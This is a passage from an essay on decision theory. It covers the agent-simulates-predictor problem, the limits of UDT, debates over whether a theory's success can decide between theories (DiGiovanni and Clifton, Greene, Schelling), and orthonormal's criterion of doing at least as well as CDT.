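FairBot does badly against WaitFairBot because it cannot prove enough, but an agent can also do badly because it can work out too much. This happens in a problem called agent simulates predictor, where a predictor with limited computing power offers the agent Newcomb's boxes. The predictor reads the agent's code, reasons about it for a while, and fills the opaque box if it concludes that the agent will one-box. The agent has the predictor's code and far more computing power, so it runs the predictor's entire calculation before choosing.

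Once the agent knows the prediction, two-boxing looks better by $1,000 whatever the prediction was. The predictor can foresee this without reproducing the agent's long calculation, because it only has to notice that the agent will take both boxes whatever the calculation shows. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that cannot run the calculation may treat the prediction as depending on its own decision and one-box. If its code is simple enough for the predictor to understand, the weaker agent gets $1,000,000.

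UDT avoids a similar loss when both boxes are transparent, because it chooses its policy as if it had not yet observed anything. But an agent that simulates the predictor learns the contents by calculation instead of observation, so UDT's rule does not clearly apply. The agent would have to choose a policy before doing certain calculations, and the definition of UDT does not specify which ones. An agent that stops calculating too soon could miss something important, such as whether the predictor has read its code.

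A programmer who expects this predictor can avoid the problem by making it easy to prove that the program one-boxes, as orthonormal advises for Newcomb's problem in the tournament. That works for one game but does not give a general rule for when to calculate.

It is also unclear whether the problem is fair. The predictor tries to respond only to what the agent will do, but it can recognize one-boxing only in agents it understands. Two agents that both one-box might get different amounts because one has more complicated code.

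If one theory did well when the agent could simulate the predictor, and another did well in all other cases, a designer could combine them into a theory that identifies the kind of problem and then applies the better-suited one. If the combined theory classified problems correctly, it would outperform both. But it would need a general way of classifying them, since a list of special cases would violate orthonormal's fifth criterion. Omega could also run the combined theory and build a ten-box problem against it.

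### Whether winning can settle the choice

Most of these comparisons assume that one theory is better than another if its followers do better. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI safety researchers DiGiovanni and Clifton dispute how much this standard can settle.

They accept that it is bad to carry out a plan when one is certain that another would have been better. Dutch book arguments show that agents who violate certain rules are disposed to do this. But the arguments show only that an agent should behave as if it had some starting probabilities and some utility function. They do not establish which probabilities the agent should have, or that it must calculate with probabilities at all. An agent might use ranges instead of exact probabilities and follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule that identifies the plans those ranges permit. It could then choose among those plans on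 other grounds and still avoid sure losses.

The modified causal theory that refuses to buy the seller's boxes illustrates the same limit, since it avoids that sure loss but still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality" weakens the argument further. It treats a person at different times as different decision-makers, so someone choosing on Tuesday may have no duty to protect the person who chose on Monday from a sure loss.

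DiGiovanni and Clifton consider three other things that winning could mean:

- **Success in the long run.** An agent that keeps trying strategies and repeats the best ones may eventually do about as well as possible. But this assumes that the agent can observe how well it has done and always try again, whereas some mistakes are permanent.
- **Success in the past.** A good record is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it work before is still present. Intuition may be a good judge of character and a poor guide to the stock market. Past success alone cannot justify the belief that conditions are still similar, since that would start a regress.
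- **Agreement with intuition.** Someone might feel that refusing to pay a blackmailer wins and prefer CDT to EDT for that reason. But the feeling is not a measure of how well either theory's followers do.

They conclude that people also need principles that do not rest on performance, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses.

Greene's approach suggests the best reply to this argument, though he was not responding to it. He tests theories on imagined experiments in which the agent's probabilities match the real chances. The average result then follows from the description of the problem, so the test doesn't require a past record or endless real attempts.

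He also argues that we can identify a good rule by its results when abstract principles do not single one out. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to favor either answer, and random choices match half the time. Most people say heads. If 80% do, two people match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The rule "say heads" is better than choosing at random, even though nobody has derived it from axioms of rational choice.

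This answers the objections about the long run and the past, but someone still has to decide which problems to include and whether to compare acts or whole theories. Using success to settle those questions would be circular. Greene suspects that no theory does best on every appropriate problem. On his view, the rational act in a problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best on that problem, even if another theory does better on others.

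The argument from reflective consistency does not need a general standard of winning. Yudkowsky claims that a CDT agent that cares only about outcomes can have a reason, by its own standards, to adopt a different decision procedure. He does not claim that this proves CDT irrational. The procedure the agent would adopt is not necessarily TDT, as the example of son of CDT shows.

### Doing at least as well as CDT

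orthonormal's second criterion requires a theory's answers to be at least as good as CDT's. If this covered every problem anyone could describe, no rival could meet it, because an Omega could always reward people for following CDT. In the tournament series, orthonormal aimed for something more modest, which was to do better than earlier theories in some games, without doing worse in others, across a wide range of plausible games. (UDT is a deliberate exception.)

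Even the requirement to get one-player games right needs care. If Omega simulates a TDT agent no matter who is playing, its behavior doesn't depend on the player's code. By the earlier test, this is a one-player game, and TDT's answer earns $1,000 less than the best one. A defender of TDT could reply that the simulated agent counts as a second player. That reply assumes part of TDT's view of what an agent decides, since a causal decision theorist would regard the simulation as a settled fact about the boxes.

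Alternatively, the criterion could compare average results, weighting each problem by how often the agent expects to meet it. Suppose that a fraction f of problems are Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a fraction g have an Omega that simulates a TDT agent whoever is playing, and a fraction h have an Omega that leaves the opaque box empty only for TDT's followers. If the two theories do equally well on all other problems, TDT's average lead over CDT is

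999,000f − 1,000g − 1,000,000h

If h is zero, TDT is ahead unless the simulating Omega is more than 999 times as common as Newcomb's problem. But an Omega that penalizes TDT's followers cancels TDT's advantage if it is about as common as Newcomb's problem. There is some reason to expect such an Omega to be rarer, because Parfit's driver has an ordinary motive for caring whether the hitchhiker will pay but no obvious motive for caring which decision theory he follows. That is a judgment about the world, and it could change. Someone who is unsure how common these problems are has a reason not to commit to one formal theory for all future decisions.
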